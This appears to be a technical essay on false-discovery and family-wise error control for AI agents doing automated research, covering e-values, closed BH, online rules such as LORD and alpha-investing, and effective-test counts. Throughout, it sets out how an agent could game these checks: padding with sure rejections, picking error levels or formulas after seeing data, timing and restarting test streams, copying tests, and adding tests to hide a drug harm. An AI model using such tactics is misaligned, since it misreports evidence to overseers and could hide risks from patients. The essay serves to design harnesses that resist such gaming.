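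The list passes. An older procedure called e-BH, which applies BH to the reciprocals of the e-values, rejects only the first two nulls. (The paper's count for e-BH is one, but 39 clears the second threshold of 30.)

The same check shows which shorter lists the analyst may report. Here, all are permitted except the third hypothesis alone, which would need an e-value of 20. Even after looking at all the data, the analyst can drop a discovery that seems biologically implausible and keep the FDR guarantee, which BH would not allow.

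The analyst can also choose the error rate after seeing the e-values. The FDR and the FWER are the same for a list of one hypothesis, because the list is either entirely true or entirely false. Xu and colleagues prove that if an analyst collects every hypothesis that could be reported alone with FDR control, the collection has an FWER of at most α. In the example, the analyst may report three discoveries with FDR control or the first two with FWER control. Their suggested rule, which would suit a harness, is to use the FDR for long lists and the FWER for short ones, since an average false share is not very informative about a list of two or three.

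An agent that wants complete freedom to trim its list must control the FWER from the start, which is stricter than controlling the FDR. Finner and Roters, whose warning about cheating with the FDR came up earlier, also proved that a procedure that controls the FDR for every possible part of a list must control the FWER for the whole list.

### What a level chosen afterwards guarantees

If the e-values do not depend on the error level, the analyst may also choose the level after seeing the data, by first picking the list of discoveries and then reporting the smallest level that permits it. In the example, that level is 3.0% for all three discoveries together and 9.1% for the third hypothesis alone.

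The guarantee is no longer ordinary FDR control, which needs an α fixed in advance. When the level depends on the data, the expected value of

(false share) / (reported level)

is at most 1. With a fixed level the two statements are identical. With a late one, a false discovery counts for more when the agent attaches a stricter level to it. A list that is entirely false counts as 100 if the agent reports it at 1% and as 10 if it reports it at 10%, and the average over all datasets, including those with no discoveries, cannot exceed 1.

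BH fails this standard. With independent true nulls, BH at level α rejects something with probability exactly α. An agent that tries 0.05 and then 0.10 reports a false list at 0.05 5% of the time and at 0.10 another 5%, so the false discovery proportion divided by the reported level averages 0.05/0.05 + 0.05/0.10 = 1.5. Fischer and Sechidis (2025), in *Choosing the nominal level post-hoc with knockoffs using e-values*, show that this average is infinite if the agent may report the smallest level at which BH rejects anything. The asterisks in many journal tables have the same fault. Marking a single p-value with one star at 0.05 and two at 0.01 gives an average of 1.8.

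A harness can restore an ordinary FDR guarantee by capping the level the agent may choose. With a cap of 0.10, the FDR under this method is at most 10%, because the share of discoveries that are false is never more than 0.10 times the ratio above.

Fischer and Sechidis tested a late level with knockoffs, a method that compares each variable with a synthetic copy and estimates the number of false discoveries from how often the copy scores higher. Like AdaPT, the method reports either nothing or at least 1/α discoveries, so at a level of 20% the minimum is five. In 2,000 simulations with three relevant variables, the ordinary method found nothing 1,490 times. In those runs, the late-level version reported an average of 3.27 variables at an average level of 31%. In the other 510 runs, both versions reported the same lists, but the late-level version did so at an average level of 18% instead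 of 20%.

Fischer and Sechidis call this a free lunch, but the 510 runs also show that a level is a poor guide to how much of a particular list is false. Only three variables were relevant, so a list of five or more was at least 40% false, yet the reported levels still fell. The guarantee is an average over all 2,000 runs, so a reader who sees only one report should not take "18%" as an estimate of how much of it is wrong.

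### What BH allows, and closed BH

BH gives an analyst almost no freedom. Xu and colleagues worked out e-values that reproduce BH and found that, unless BH rejects every hypothesis in the family, the analyst may report only the BH list or the empty list. If BH does reject every hypothesis, the analyst may report any part of the list. The formula for these e-values contains α, so they cannot support a late choice of level.

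These e-values gave no extra discoveries either, but Goeman found others that do. The resulting procedure, closed BH, never rejects fewer hypotheses than BH and needs only the same kind of positive dependence. When a p-value falls well below its threshold, closed BH uses that slack, which BH does not use, to loosen the thresholds further down the list.

The table gives the number of discoveries at a level of 0.05 on five datasets that statisticians often use for such comparisons. BY is the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, a conservative variant of BH that is valid under any dependence. Xu and colleagues derived a closed version of it.

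| Dataset | Tests | BH | Closed BH | BY | Closed BY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack trial | 15 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| US school tests | 34 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| Example data from the R package fdrtool | 4,289 | 767 | 801 | 129 | 145 |
| Breast cancer genes | 4,919 | 1,340 | 1,412 | 614 | 677 |
| Leukaemia genes | 7,128 | 1,249 | 1,275 | 617 | 648 |

Closed BH helps most when many effects are real. If BH yields no discoveries, neither does closed BH, so the ten-outcome trial still has none.

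Closed BH has more power than BH but gives the analyst almost no extra freedom. The analyst can at most swap some discoveries for the same number of others with similar p-values, a flexibility Goeman calls "essentially negligible". An analyst who has run closed BH is not allowed to go back to the BH list, even though that list is shorter and looks more cautious. A harness that offers both procedures must therefore fix which one applies. Closed BY is more flexible, because the analyst can decide afterwards whether to keep its extra discoveries or return to the BY list. However, on the fdrtool data, closed BY finds fewer than a fifth as many effects as BH.

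### The price in power

Most research software produces p-values, so an agent would usually have to convert them to e-values. A function that converts any valid p-value into an e-value is called a calibrator, and a common one is 1/(2√p). It turns the trial's smallest p-value, 0.008, into an e-value of about 5.6. The threshold for a single test at 0.05 is an e-value of 20, which requires a p-value of about 0.0006 or less.

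With ten outcomes, e-BH is even stricter. To reject exactly one null out of ten at 0.05, it requires that null's e-value to be at least 200, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.000006, while Bonferroni requires a p-value of at most 0.005. The closed version of e-BH is less strict, but still far too strict for this trial. To report any list, it must first reject the hypothesis that all ten nulls are true, which requires the average of all ten e-values to be at least 1/α. That average is 1.77, so the agent could report nothing at any level below about 57%.

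Converting an e-value back to a p-value weakens the evidence further. In an example from Ramdas and Wang, another standard calibrator turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of 9. The reciprocal of an e-value is a valid p-value, so converting back gives 1/9, or about 0.11, instead of the original 0.01.

An e-value built directly from the data loses much less. If a test statistic z has a standard normal distribution under the null, then

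½(e^(δz − δ²/2) + e^(−δz − δ²/2))

is an e-value aimed at an effect of δ standard errors in either direction. A two-sided p-value of 0.008 corresponds to z = 2.65. With δ = 3 the e-value is about 16, almost three times what the calibrator gives, and a p-value of about 0.006 is enough to reach 20. But someone has to guess the size of the effect beforehand. With δ = 1 the same data give 4.3, and with δ = 5 they give 1.1.

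E-values let a project choose late, but they usually yield fewer discoveries than Holm's method or BH fixed at 0.05 before the data arrive. A project that doesn't need to choose late should use one of those two if its harness can fix the method and level in advance. E-values make more sense for exploratory work, where nobody can tell in advance how many effects there will be or which discoveries will be worth following up.

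### What the agent can still exploit

The e-value is now the obvious thing to game. An agent that sees z = 2.65 can choose the δ that makes the e-value largest, which gives about 17. If it does this every time, the expected value under a true null is infinite. A cruder version of the trick uses the rule "125 if p ≤ 0.008, otherwise 0". This rule is a valid e-value if the agent writes it down before seeing the data, because its expected value under a true null is 125 × 0.008 = 1. An agent that writes the rule after seeing p = 0.008 is reporting 1/p, which is not an e-value.

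An agent that is unsure which construction to use can average several. The calibrator 1/(2√p) belongs to the family κp^(κ−1), and Ramdas and Wang give the average of that family over all κ between 0 and 1. This average turns a p-value of 0.008 into 5.1, slightly less than the 5.6 from 1/(2√p). Choosing the best κ after seeing the p-value would give 9.5, but the result would no longer be an e-value.

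The hypotheses must also stay fixed. If the agent keeps only the trial's three strongest outcomes, the average e-value rises from 1.77 to 3.9, and the smallest error level it can report falls from 57% to about 26%.

Padding is a greater danger here than under BH, which at a level of 0.05 never passes an outcome with a p-value above 0.05. Closed BH has no such limit. By Goeman's thresholds for a family of seven, if six tests are known effects with p-values near zero, the seventh passes with a p-value of up to 0.117. Under the e-Closure Principle with averaged e-values, adding 19 known effects can let through an outcome with an e-value of only 1, which is no evidence. The official guarantee still holds, because a list of 20 with 19 certain truths can never be more than 5% false.

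With e-values, the harness can defend against this by removing the known effects from the agent's list and checking whether the remaining treatment outcomes form a permitted list of their own. The lone outcome with an e-value of 1 would then need an e-value of at least 20. Closed BH has no equivalent check, because it never permits a shorter list.

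## Charging tests one by one and refunding discoveries

Holm's method, BH and the closed procedures need the full list of p-values before they reject anything. An agent that tests continuously never has a full list, because each result suggests the next test. It could rerun the correction whenever a p-value arrives, but Robertson, Wason and Ramdas point out in *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022) that this can keep changing past decisions. For example, a p-value of 0.008 stops passing Bonferroni when a seventh test joins the family. By then the agent may have planned further experiments around the discovery. Lindon, of Netflix, warns that false discoveries during continuous testing lead an agent to test hypotheses based on noise.

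An agent like this needs a rule that decides each test as it arrives, sets the threshold using only earlier decisions, and never revises a decision. Statisticians call this online testing.

### A budget that only shrinks

The simplest online rule, alpha-spending, works like the fixed project budget described earlier, except that the list of thresholds is endless. The thresholds still add up to at most 0.05, so the FWER is at most 5%.

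But an endless list of thresholds with a finite sum has to shrink toward zero. In one common list, the first threshold is 0.0027, the sixth is 0.0003 and the fiftieth is 0.00004. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (Ramdas, Yang and colleagues, 2017) calls it "alpha-death" when an agent has so little alpha-wealth left that it can hardly discover anything again.

The losses can be large. Robertson and colleagues applied several rules to 172,328 tests from a database of genetically altered mice, which grows as laboratories add new strains. Alpha-spending yielded 795 discoveries about the effects of genes. An online rule with refunds yielded 8,517, and BH, which uses all the p-values at once, yielded 12,907.

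### Earning budget back

Foster and Stine (2008), in *Alpha-Investing*, proposed letting each discovery earn budget for later tests. Aharoni and Rosset extended the idea in *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013). In the general version, the agent's wealth after test t is

W(t) = W(t − 1) − φₜ + Rₜψₜ.

Here φₜ is the wealth deducted for the test, ψₜ is the wealth added for a discovery, and Rₜ is 1 if the test rejects its null hypothesis and 0 otherwise. Wealth may never fall below zero. The rule must set both amounts and the threshold before the agent sees the p-value.

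A refund seems too generous until one looks at how the FDR works. Suppose the tests are independent and an extra discovery never lowers a later threshold. Ramdas and colleagues show that the FDR is then at most the expected value of

(sum of all thresholds so far) / (number of discoveries so far),

with the denominator set to 1 if there are no discoveries. Keeping this ratio at or below 0.05 therefore keeps the FDR at or below 5%. Each discovery raises the denominator by one, which makes room for another 0.05 of thresholds. The first discovery is an exception, because the denominator was already 1, so the starting wealth and the first reward together may not exceed 0.05.

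### LORD

The best-known rule of this kind is LORD, short for "levels based on recent discovery", by Javanmard and Montanari. Its threshold for test t is

αₜ = γ(t) × W₀ + (α − W₀) × [γ(t − τ₁) + γ(t − τ₂) + …].

- α is the target FDR and W₀ is the starting wealth. The examples below use 0.05 and 0.005.
- γ is a fixed list of shares that add up to 1. The usual list begins 0.0535, 0.0116, 0.0099, 0.0082, 0.0070.
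- γ(t) × W₀ is the part of the starting wealth that goes to test t.
- τ₁, τ₂ and so on are the positions of the earlier discoveries. Each discovery earns α − W₀, here 0.045, and LORD spreads this over the following tests. The next test gets 5.35% of it, the one after gets 1.16%, and so on.

The first test has a threshold of 0.0535 × 0.005 = 0.00027. If the first five tests produce no discoveries, the threshold for the sixth is just its share of the starting wealth, about 0.00003.

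Now let the agent begin with five sure rejections, such as the tests of height against weight that it could use to pad a BH family. The sixth test then receives the first share of the fifth reward, the second share of the fourth, and so on back to the first reward:

0.045 × (0.0535 + 0.0116 + 0.0099 + 0.0082 + 0.0070) + 0.00003 = 0.0041.

The threshold is now more than 130 times higher than it was after five failures, and the agent has learned nothing about the treatment. The first sure rejection used 0.00027 of the error budget and added 0.045 to it.

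### How many sure rejections an agent needs

The smallest p-value in the ten-outcome trial, 0.008, is still above the threshold of 0.0041. The later shares are small, so the threshold rises slowly, and the agent needs 49 sure rejections to raise it above 0.008. LORD++, an improved version by Ramdas and colleagues, returns the full 0.05 for every discovery after the first, so the agent needs only 32.

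Under LORD, an agent would need more than 130,000 sure rejections to reject the hypothesis with the second-smallest p-value, 0.021. Other online rules are much easier to exploit. The table shows how each rule treats an agent that has made only sure rejections. The formulas come from Bioconductor's documentation for its online-testing software, except for Foster and Stine's original rule, which is added for comparison. Every rule has a target of 0.05, and those that use a starting wealth begin with 0.005.

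| Rule | First threshold | After 1 sure rejection | After 5 | After 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-spending | 0.0027 | 0.0006 | 0.0003 | 0.00004 |
| LOND | 0.0027 | 0.0012 | 0.0018 | 0.0021 |
| LORD | 0.0003 | 0.0025 | 0.0041 | 0.0080 |
| SAFFRON | 0.0011 | 0.011 | 0.055 | 0.50 |
| Alpha-investing, staking all wealth | 0.0050 | 0.052 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

In Foster and Stine's rule, the agent decides how much of its wealth to stake on each test, and a discovery returns the stake plus 0.05. Five sure rejections raise the wealth from 0.005 to 0.255, which is enough for a test at a level of 0.20. SAFFRON estimates how many of the nulls are true and deducts nothing for tests with p-values up to 0.5. Every past reward therefore still contributes its largest share to the next test during a run of sure rejections. After one sure rejection, a p-value of 0.008 can pass, and after eleven, a p-value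 of 0.12 can.

LOND sets each test's threshold by taking the next value from a shrinking list and multiplying it by one more than the number of discoveries so far. With its usual list, the threshold never exceeds 0.0027, whatever the results, so an agent can't turn a p-value of 0.008 into a discovery by first testing hypotheses it knows will be rejected. The same limit also excludes a real effect with a p-value of 0.005.

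### What the guarantee covers

Suppose an agent using LORD alternates 100 tests of known effects with 100 tests of a useless treatment, and all the tests are independent. The agent has about a 42% chance of making at least one false discovery about the treatment. Without the tests of known effects, the chance would be about 0.1%.

LORD's theorem covers only the FDR of the complete list of discoveries. As with a padded BH family, that FDR stays low, at about 0.5%, but the FDR among the discoveries about the treatment is 42%.

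Ramdas and colleagues call this piggybacking, and it can happen unintentionally. If most of a company's product changes work one year and few work the next, the wealth from the first year allows a burst of false discoveries in the second. Cook, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Cost-aware Generalized α-investing for Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, describe the deliberate version, in which an investigator tests easy hypotheses first and uses the wealth gained to test doubtful ones. They add that Foster and Stine had already discussed the ethics of sorting tests this way.

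### Timing

An agent under LORD also gains by choosing when to run a doubtful test. The test right after a discovery gets 5.35% of the reward, and the next one gets only 1.16%. After five sure rejections the threshold is 0.0041, but one failure to reject lowers it to 0.0020.

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) describes software that forces an AI agent's tests through such a rule. In one example, the agent tried five ways of improving a classifier, and the first and third were discoveries. The thresholds were, in order, 0.00027, 0.00247, 0.00057, 0.00290 and 0.00093. A p-value of 0.002 would have passed only in second or fourth place, directly after a discovery. An agent that knows this can put its weakest idea right after its safest one.

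Timing is more valuable to an agent that can retest. Robertson and colleagues note that an analyst may test the same p-value again later, when there is more wealth, as long as the analyst knows only that it failed and not its value. So an outcome that fails at the 0.0005 level can legitimately be retested after a run of sure rejections. If the agent can see in the log that the p-value was 0.008, it also knows how many sure rejections it needs first, and the retest is no longer legitimate.

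### Restarting the stream

After five failures, an agent can close its stream and open another, which raises the threshold from 0.00003 back to 0.00027, about nine times higher. In a single LORD stream of true nulls, the chance of at least one false discovery is at most the starting wealth, 0.5%. An agent that restarts before every test keeps the threshold at 0.00027, and over 1,000 independent true nulls its chance of at least one false discovery is about 24%.

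The agent can do better by starting each stream with a test of one known effect. The next test then has a threshold of 0.0025, and after 21 such streams the chance of a false discovery about the treatment exceeds 5%.

### Which moves break the theorem

An agent can test hypotheses it is sure to reject without violating the theorem's conditions. Under the theorem, earlier results may influence both the choice of the next hypothesis and its threshold, and true discoveries may be as obvious as the agent likes. The agent may also run a doubtful test right after an expected success, as long as it hasn't seen the doubtful test's p-value.

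The theorem fails if the agent looks at the p-values before choosing the order of the tests, because a p-value is then no longer valid for the position in which the agent tests it. Suppose ten independent true nulls follow 49 sure rejections. Testing the ten in a fixed order produces at least one false discovery 4.6% of the time. If the agent computes all ten p-values and tests the smallest one first, this rises to 7.7%.

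After a restart, the theorem still holds within each stream, but no theorem limits the FDR of the discoveries pooled across streams. An agent that reports only the stream that went well has chosen it based on its results, so the guarantee fails even for that stream.

Sargsyan writes that LORD++ controls the FDR at any stopping time, but Xu and Ramdas (2021), in *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing*, explain that the proofs cover only stopping times fixed in advance. If the agent stops when its record looks good, LORD controls only the marginal FDR, which is the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of all discoveries. Xu and Ramdas's rule, SupLORD, controls the ordinary FDR in this case too.

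The FDR proof also assumes that the p-values of true nulls are independent of one another and of the rest. An agent that keeps testing the same patients' data violates this assumption, even if it isn't gaming anything. In simulations that Robertson and colleagues summarize, with correlations of 0.5 or −0.5, LORD++ stayed within its target FDR, but SAFFRON sometimes exceeded it. *e-GAI* (2025) replaces p-values with e-values to handle dependence.

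### Forgetting old discoveries

Ramdas and colleagues wrote their paper partly to deal with piggybacking. Their first remedy, a decaying memory, multiplies the weight of every past discovery by a factor δ with each new test. With δ = 0.9, a discovery counts as 0.9 after one more test and 0.35 after ten. The same factor shrinks the rewards, so the rule controls a version of the FDR that depends mostly on recent discoveries.

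With δ = 0.9, no run of sure rejections can raise LORD++'s threshold above about 0.0046, so a p-value of 0.008 never passes. With δ = 0.99, the ceiling is about 0.009, so that p-value can pass. Ramdas and colleagues tested δ = 0.99 on 1,000 mostly real effects followed by 1,000 mostly true nulls. That setting removed most of the spike in false discoveries after the switch to mostly nulls, with little loss of power.

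Decay protects much less against an agent that chooses when to run its tests, because a test right after a discovery loses only a tenth of its share when δ = 0.9. For the agent that alternates known effects with useless treatments, adding this decay to LORD lowers the chance of a false discovery from 42% to about 26%.

It also reduces the wealth of honest agents, who then run out sooner. In another simulation by Ramdas and colleagues, only 1% of hypotheses were real effects, and the agent's wealth fell to zero and never recovered. To fix this, they let the agent abstain from testing until its past discoveries have faded, and then reset the stream. This suits a company that can wait a few months. But an agent that controls the clock can run through the waiting period with empty steps. With δ = 0.99, one past discovery and the reset point in their simulation, it needs 230 of them to get a fresh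 start. The harness should therefore advance the clock only when something outside the agent's control happens, such as new data arriving.

### Weighting discoveries by importance

The second remedy gives each hypothesis an importance weight u. A discovery with weight u counts as u discoveries in the FDR, and the reward for each discovery after the first is at most the charge for the test plus 0.05u. If a known effect has a weight of 0.01, the reward for discovering it exceeds the charge by at most 0.0005.

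Weights also make the error rate more informative. If 49 known effects have a weight of 0.01 each and a doubtful outcome has a weight of 1, a false discovery of that outcome makes up 1/1.49, or 67%, of the weighted list. Without weights, it would make up 2%.

The theorem holds for any weights that depend only on past decisions, even absurd ones, so an agent can mark a test of height against weight as highly important without violating any assumption. Someone other than the agent therefore has to set the weights, including for hypotheses that the agent may invent at any hour.

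Ramdas and colleagues also allow a prior weight, which expresses how likely an effect is to be real. A high weight makes a discovery easier but lowers its reward, which they argue keeps the analyst honest. However, an agent can still give a low weight to a hypothesis it is sure to reject, since the hypothesis will be rejected anyway and the discovery brings a larger reward. In their simulation, giving real effects weights below 1 increased the number of discoveries.

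Cook and colleagues set the amount deducted for each test so that the agent's wealth is not expected to change. For a test that is almost certain to succeed, the deduction is almost equal to the reward. In one simulated run of 100 mostly real effects followed by 100 mostly true nulls, an earlier rule made eight false rejections after the switch, and theirs made none. But the deduction depends on the probability that the null is true, so an agent that describes a known effect as doubtful has little deducted. Honest mistakes about this probability matter too. When 90% of the nulls were true and the method assumed 85%, it ran out of wealth sooner and performed 273 fewer tests.

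### Paying only for new hypotheses

The theorem sets a maximum reward but no minimum, so a harness may give no reward for some discoveries. It could keep a register of established effects and reward only discoveries that are not on it. Testing five known effects would then leave LORD's next threshold at 0.00003, the same as after five failures. Tests that only check the data could run outside the stream so they don't use up a position.

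This addresses the problem more directly than decay does, but someone has to decide what counts as new. An agent may know from its training data that an effect is real even though the register doesn't list it, or it may register a near-copy of an earlier success. The rule also awards no wealth for replications, so an honest agent that spends a month confirming earlier results would have little wealth left to test its own ideas.

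### Refunding only the price, or nothing

Much of the trouble comes from returning 0.045 for a test that used only 0.00027. Online fallback returns only the threshold of a rejected test and adds it to the next one. According to Bioconductor's documentation, it controls the FWER under any dependence. With the same list of shares as in the alpha-spending example, 49 sure rejections raise the next threshold to 0.0089, so a p-value of 0.008 passes. Unlike LORD's threshold of 0.0080, this one is harmless, because the agent has only collected its unused budget in one place and the chance of any false discovery in the whole stream is still at most 5%.

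Alpha-spending gives no refund for discoveries, so tests that are sure to reject only use up thresholds. Its guarantee is also the easiest to verify. Sargsyan's machine-checked proof covers only this case, because it assumes that the thresholds add up to no more than the starting wealth. The proof does not cover the classifier example, where the five thresholds add up to 0.0071, more than the starting wealth of 0.005 implied by the first threshold.

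Refunds help in a long project, as the mouse database shows, but they may not help at all in a short one. Robertson and colleagues applied the rules to STAMPEDE, a long-running prostate cancer trial that adds new treatments over time. Seven treatments had reported results, and the calculation allowed for 20. Alpha-spending at 0.05/20 = 0.0025 per treatment found one effective treatment, with a p-value of 0.001. LORD++ found none, and its threshold for the eighth treatment had fallen to 0.0002. For an agent running a few dozen tests with a known maximum, a fixed budget is harder to game and, when few effects are real, often at least as powerful.

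## Counting redundant and correlated tests

An agent can benefit from running the same test twice, even though every extra test makes the threshold stricter under Bonferroni or uses up part of a fixed budget. Copies can loosen the thresholds under BH, restore some of the error budget under LORD, and lower some estimates of how many tests the agent ran. Extra tests can also hide a result that the agent would rather not report.

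An agent could copy a test exactly by rerunning it with earnings in thousands of dollars instead of dollars. It could make a near-copy by using the logarithm of earnings or adding one control variable.

### Copies under Bonferroni and Holm

Suppose the smallest p-value among ten outcomes is 0.0048. It passes Bonferroni's threshold of 0.005, but adding a copy of that outcome lowers the threshold to 0.05/11 = 0.0045, and it fails. It also fails under Holm's method, which starts with the same comparison. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* notes that including two methods that are secretly the same in a comparison adds no information and only makes Holm's criteria harder to meet. If the outcome passes despite the lower threshold, Holm's method rejects the null hypothesis for both copies, and the remaining outcomes have the same thresholds as they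 would without the copy.

### Copies added after looking

With BH, by contrast, adding tests can help a result pass. In the ten-outcome trial, adding a copy of the test with p = 0.008 raises that test's threshold to 0.0091, so it passes. Adding a known effect does the same, because BH sets thresholds by rank, regardless of what each test measures.

Adding known effects keeps the official FDR low, but copying a true null that has a small p-value by chance raises it, because the copies are all false discoveries. If an agent tests ten independent true nulls and copies whichever has the smallest p-value, the FDR rises from 5% to 9% with one copy, 24% with ten and 37% with 90. With more copies it approaches 40%, the rate without any correction.

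The copies don't have to be exact. Five near-copies of the first outcome would all pass, along with the original, if all six p-values were at most 6 × 0.05/15 = 0.02.

BY, the conservative variant of BH, gives only limited protection against duplicated tests. It runs BH at the level α/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m). Twelve copies of a test are still enough for its p-value of 0.008 to pass, and with ten true nulls an agent can push the error rate to about 9%. BY's guarantee holds under any dependence within a fixed list of tests, but not when the agent extends the list after seeing which p-value is smallest.

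### Copies fixed in advance

BH's guarantee still holds if the agent chooses the copies before seeing any p-values. For example, entering each of ten independent outcomes twice doesn't change the results, because every p-value's rank doubles along with the size of the family.

Copying only one outcome works like giving it a larger share of the error budget. With 90 planned copies of the first outcome, that outcome passes if its p-value is at most 0.0455. Each of the other nine needs a p-value of at most 0.0005 if it is the only outcome with a small one. These ten thresholds add up to 0.05.

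Copying an effect still causes a problem when the effect is real. Suppose an agent plans ten versions of one effect that is sure to pass, alongside nine independent true nulls. BH's official FDR is 2.4%, but the chance of a false discovery among the nine nulls is 23%, compared with 9% if the effect appears once. Counting the ten versions as one discovery gives an FDR of about 12%.

*Many Phenotypes without Many False Discoveries* (2015) describes the same problem in genetics, where researchers test many genetic variants against many traits. Running BH on all the pairs does not control the FDR of the list of variants that affect at least one trait. Discoveries also come in clumps, because neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together. Katsevich and colleagues show that Focused BH can count each clump as one discovery and still control the FDR under positive dependence, given a suitable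 clumping rule. If the ten-outcome trial with one copy counted the copy and its original as one discovery, the estimated false share at 0.008 would be 11 × 0.008/1 = 8.8%, which is too high to pass.

### How much dependence BH tolerates

BH's guarantee holds under a form of positive dependence called positive regression dependence on the subset of true nulls (PRDS). Copies of otherwise independent tests satisfy PRDS, as do one-sided tests with normally distributed statistics and no negative correlations.

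Two-sided tests are harder, because a strong result in either direction gives a small p-value. For about twenty years, statisticians widely believed that BH controlled the FDR for correlated two-sided normal tests too. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) disproved this with an example in which BH at a level of 1% has an FDR above 1.04%. GPT-5.6 Pro found the proof in about 90 minutes. In the example, a shared random factor makes many true nulls look significant and strengthens the real effects at the same time. The stronger effects loosen BH's threshold just when more nulls are close to it.

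Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, found worse cases. At a level of 5%, the FDR can reach at least 6.3% for two-sided tests and 8.1% for one-sided tests. The one-sided result requires negative correlations between true nulls and real effects. Small families of tests leave less room for inflation, at least for one-sided tests. Lyu and Wang (2026), in *On the false discovery rate of one-sided p-values under Gaussian dependence*, give an example with eight hypotheses in which the FDR is 5.25% instead of 5%.

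These increases are small compared with the 37% from copying a test after looking, and an agent would have to engineer an unusual pattern of correlations to get them. Ordinary correlation can do more harm by making the number of false discoveries erratic. Kluger and Owen (2021), in *A central limit theorem for the Benjamini-Hochberg false discovery proportion*, found that when a dataset has many strong, long-range correlations, BH may usually make no false discoveries but occasionally make a great many. In the extreme case where an agent tests 100 copies of one true null, the FDR is 5%, but the agent reports either nothing or 100 false discoveries.

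### Refunds for copies of one discovery

Under LORD, an agent needed 49 guaranteed rejections to raise the next test's threshold above 0.008. It can get them by testing one real effect and then running 48 copies of that test. The copies don't violate LORD's assumptions, because its FDR proof places conditions only on the p-values of true nulls.

Copying a false discovery breaks an assumption behind LORD's proof: whatever the earlier decisions were, a true null has at most an αₜ chance of passing a threshold of αₜ. Suppose a true null passes LORD's first threshold of 0.00027 by luck. The next threshold is 0.0025, so a true null should have at most a 0.25% chance of passing it, but an exact copy of the first test is certain to pass.

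The agent that alternated 100 tests of known effects with 100 tests of a useless treatment had an official FDR of about 0.5%, though it had a 42% chance of making at least one false discovery. If it tests one more known effect and then runs 1,000 copies of every test that found a treatment effect, the FDR of its complete list of discoveries rises to nearly 40%. The agent may think of these copies as robustness checks, since it doesn't know that the discoveries are false.

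### Padding to hide an effect

An agent may also want a result to miss significance. Suppose a drug trial tests 12 possible harms and one has a p-value of 0.004. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.05/12 = 0.0042, so that harm is significant. If the agent adds a thirteenth test, the threshold drops to 0.0038 and the harm is no longer significant. The added test can be a near-copy of any outcome that wasn't going to be significant anyway, and the agent can present the stricter threshold as caution.

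Holm's method gives the same answer if the harm has the smallest p-value. BH can be harder to exploit this way. If two other harms have smaller p-values, the harm with p = 0.004 ranks third and has a threshold of 0.0125, so the agent needs 26 extra tests to hide it. Setting each test's share of the allowed error rate before the trial solves the problem, because tests added later can't change the harm's threshold.

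In its 2002 paper on multiplicity, the EMEA recognised that correcting a long list of safety tests can be counterproductive, because those tests are meant to flag possible risks. A missed harm is usually worse than a false alarm that a further study can check.

The closest published evidence from humans concerns a slightly different behaviour, involving tests that researchers want to be nonsignificant. *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred* (Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues, 2019) examined such tests in behavioural ecology, where researchers often check whether their treatment and control groups happen to differ in something like body size, since a difference would weaken the experiment. About 5% of these tests should be significant by chance, so at least 12 or 13 of the 250 articles that reported them should have contained a significant difference, but only four did.

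Chuard and colleagues use "reverse P-hacking" to mean adjusting data or analyses until a significant result disappears. They expected this to leave a cluster of p-values just above 0.05 and found none, so they think it more likely that researchers left out unwelcome results. This shows a motive for hiding significant results, but not that anyone used a correction to do it. An agent with a complete log can't omit the test, so padding the correction with extra tests becomes more attractive.

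### Long lists that look rigorous

A very small p-value can survive a large correction, so an agent can add trivial tests to look thorough. With a p-value of 0.00001, Bonferroni over 300 tests still gives an adjusted p-value of 0.003. The agent can then truthfully report that the result survives correction for 300 tests, but if 290 of them are near-copies, the agent may never have tried the few analyses that would have challenged the result.

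Near-copies also make poor robustness checks. Suppose a true null has a p-value of 0.008 by luck. A second test whose statistic correlates at 0.95 with the first's then has a 96% chance of a p-value at or below 0.05. If the agent runs 20 such checks, about 19 will also be significant at that level, even though the discovery is false.

### Estimating an effective number of tests

One way to handle copies of a test is to count each as less than a full test. Geneticists have done this for years, because a Bonferroni correction over thousands of correlated variants is too strict. They estimate an effective number of independent tests, M_eff, and use 0.05/M_eff as the threshold.

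The calculation starts from a matrix of the correlations between the tests. Take three tests with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 2, 0.5 and 0.5. With M tests there are M eigenvalues, and each measures how much of the variation lies in one of M uncorrelated directions. They always add up to M. The eigenvalues are all 1 if the tests are independent, but if all the tests are copies of one another, one eigenvalue equals M and the rest are zero.

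Nyholt's formula uses the variance of the eigenvalues, here 0.75:

M_eff = 1 + (M − 1)(1 − Var(λ)/M) = 1 + 2 × (1 − 0.75/3) = 2.5.

Li and Ji's formula adds the fractional part of every eigenvalue, plus 1 for each eigenvalue that is at least 1. The eigenvalue of 2 contributes 1, and the others contribute 0.5 each, so M_eff is 2.

Nyholt's formula therefore gives a threshold of 0.02, and Li and Ji's gives 0.025. If all three nulls are true and the tests are two-sided with normal statistics, the actual FWER is 5.3% with Nyholt's threshold and 6.5% with Li and Ji's.

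*A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* (Cinar and Viechtbauer, 2022) simulated data for 30,910 genes with no effects. Bonferroni with Li and Ji's count averaged an error rate of 5%, but the rate was well above that for some genes. *So Many Correlated Tests, So Little Time!* (Conneely and Boehnke, 2007) explains that the right threshold depends on the joint distribution of all the test statistics, which one number can't capture. It cites simulations in which the error rate of Nyholt's method ranged from under 3% to over 7%.

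### How an agent can lower the count

The simplest trick is to choose the formula for the effective number of tests after seeing the results. For one gene with 23 tests, Cinar and Viechtbauer calculated effective numbers of 20, 18, 15 and 13 with four published formulas. The corresponding adjusted p-values were 0.060, 0.054, 0.045 and 0.039, so an agent could choose a formula that put the result on either side of the 0.05 threshold. A simulation of the joint distribution gave 0.052.

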